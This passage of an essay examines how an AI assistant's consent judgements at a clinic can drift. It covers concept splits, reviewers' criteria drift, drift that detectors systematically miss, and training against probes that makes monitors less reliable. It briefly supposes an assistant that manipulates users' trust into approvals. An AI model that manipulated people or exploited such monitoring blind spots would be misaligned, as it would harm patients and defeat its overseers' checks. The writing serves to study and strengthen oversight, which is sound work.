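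*Diachronic interpretability and machine learning systems* (Delacroix, 2022) gives a further reason to keep standards open to change. Legal and ethical practices depend on people continually restating and disputing conflicting values, and would wither if people stopped calling for better ways of doing things. Delacroix therefore wants people to be able to contest a system's outputs in five years as well as today, and calls the features this requires "ensemble contestability". According to a seminar summary in COHUBICOL's *keep the change preserving hermeneutical justice and normative agency in law*, Delacroix also warned that relying too much on automated systems could weaken people's ability to make such judgements. If an assistant always decided what counts as consent, clinic staff might become worse at noticing when it was wrong.

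The clinic can respond to both concerns by separating measurement from revision. It would keep dated reference verdicts fixed to compare versions, and change the standard only by explicit decision, recording who made the decision and why. After a revision, it would score the assistant against both the old and new verdicts. This resembles Li and colleagues' proposal that designers specify who may revise a system's goal. It doesn't ensure that those people decide well, but it prevents a change in feedback from changing values without anyone deciding to change them.

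The clinic should compare each version with the original as well as with the version before it. If it accepts updates that each change up to 2% of verdicts on the reference set, 20 updates could together change 40%.

### When a concept splits or is replaced

Sometimes the old labels no longer capture the distinction that matters. Spizzirri gives the example of an assistant that gains users' trust until they approve actions they would otherwise have refused. "Consent" can then mean either explicit approval, which the assistant still gets, or a choice free of manipulation, which it may not get. Until reviewers make this distinction, they keep labeling such cases as consent, and no detector that uses their labels finds a problem. Once they make it, error rates from before and after cannot be compared because the labels mean different things.

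Spizzirri argues that retraining on new preference data doesn't solve this, because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems too pessimistic if reviewers can learn the new distinction and apply it to cases. Some old labels also remain useful. If free consent comes to require explicit approval as well, every case already labelled "no consent" keeps its label. In a reference set of 2,000 cases with 600 labelled "consent", reviewers need to reassess only those 600.

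Image classification has a similar problem when labels become more detailed. *CLEO* (2024) describes a dataset whose "billboard" class was split into advertisements, information signs and store signs. In *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022) tested how useful old labels remain after such a change. They trained a classifier on 123 broad groups of living things, then trained it further to distinguish 810 species. It reached 73.6% accuracy when the further training used only new images with species labels, and 84.3% when it also used the older images with their broad labels. This was close to the 84.5% achieved when every image had a species label.

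Lin and colleagues recommend labelling new images instead of relabelling old ones, since this gives more labelled data for the same effort. That makes sense for training, but to compare versions of an assistant before and after a category splits, the clinic has to relabel the old cases. Old labels are also less helpful when categories merge as well as split. On street scenes where this happened, the method that used the relation between broad and detailed labels did no better than simply training on both. Biologists also agree on most species far more readily than reviewers are likely to agree on whether someone's trust was manipulated.

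A concept can also stop making sense when a system adopts a new model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal refers to things in its old model and may be undefined in the new one. Suppose the clinic's assistant treats each record as information about one patient and asks that patient for consent. If it later models a genetic test as information about a whole family, "the person this record is about" no longer picks out one individual. The assistant might ask only the person tested, or every close relative. If all the old cases involved records about one person, their labels can't be used to choose between these rules. The assistant should refer such cases to a person, at least when the two rules give different answers.

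### Refinement that looks like drift

Suppose 5% of the clinic's reference cases involve patients who never replied, and the original reviewers counted their silence as consent. An updated assistant doesn't count silence as consent in any of these cases, so its disagreement with the reference set rises by 5 percentage points. The rise would have been the same if the reviewers had required a yes and the assistant had started to accept silence. An error-based detector would raise the same alarm for both changes, even though the first protects patients better and the second protects them less.

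Human reviewers change their standards too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports a study of nine practitioners who graded a language model's attempts to extract well-known names from tweets. Five revised their criteria as they graded, which the paper calls "criteria drift". Two began by requiring every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing the model's outputs, they wanted to require this only of most items. One participant said it was hard to know what to want before seeing the outputs.

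That may be a real improvement, since people often can't foresee every case when they write a rule. But the graders may also have lowered their standard to suit the model. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this question about both human and AI graders but doesn't answer it. If the clinic's reviewers see hundreds of cases in which the assistant accepted silence, they may start to find that reasonable.

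The clinic could test for this by showing different outputs to two similar groups of reviewers, then asking both to judge the same new cases. If each group's standard has moved towards the outputs it saw, the outputs probably influenced the change. The clinic could also ask people who haven't seen the assistant's work to judge the proposed rule and the reasons for it. Agreement among them would support the revision, though they might all share a mistaken view.

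A change in the assistant that doesn't follow a human decision is harder to defend as refinement. Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that different training algorithms led to different values in language models even with the same preference data. If the clinic's assistant changes its verdicts after an update with the same labels and instructions, the training method may be responsible. The new verdicts could still be better, but the clinic should review them before accepting them.

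### Drift that correction leaves behind

Correcting a system whenever a detector raises an alarm can let the drift that the detector misses build up. Suppose the clinic runs many copies of its assistant, each with its own saved notes. Each month, 4% of the sound copies drift in a way that the detector can detect, and the clinic replaces them with sound ones. Another 1% drift in a way that it always misses, and these stay in use. After 50 months, 39% of the copies have drifted undetected. Alarms have fallen from 4% of copies a month to 2.4%, because fewer sound copies are left to drift. The clinic might take the decline as a sign that its corrections are working.

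The result depends on the detector missing the same drifted copies every month. If it instead missed a random 20% of drifted copies each month, it would catch most of those later, and only about 1.2% of copies would be in use with undetected drift at any time.

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal) develops this argument with toy models. In one simulation, detection also removed the copies that drifted fastest, so the share of aligned agents fell only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In another, training against a detector both corrected the model and made the detector less reliable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar result in an experiment with a real model, where a fixed probe used as a training target stopped flagging harmful outputs, although a new probe could still have distinguished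 them from harmless ones.

Clymer and colleagues' general hypothesis is that AI systems usually drift into misalignment after enough modifications, but they consider it probably false for current language-model agents. The models they discuss have mostly not drifted this way, and developers might improve their detectors faster than undetected drift builds up. The argument also assumes that there are many more ways for a system to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. The narrower point about blind spots doesn't need that assumption, because a correction process can't remove errors it doesn't find.

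The clinic can therefore keep some checks separate from training. Each month, reviewers could judge a random sample of cases, and the clinic could exclude the cases and verdicts from the data it uses to correct the assistant. If the clinic used the results to choose between versions of the assistant, they would still influence it indirectly, so the clinic would need new cases from time to time. Reviewers who had come to accept silence as consent would miss the drift too, which is a reason to include patients among them.
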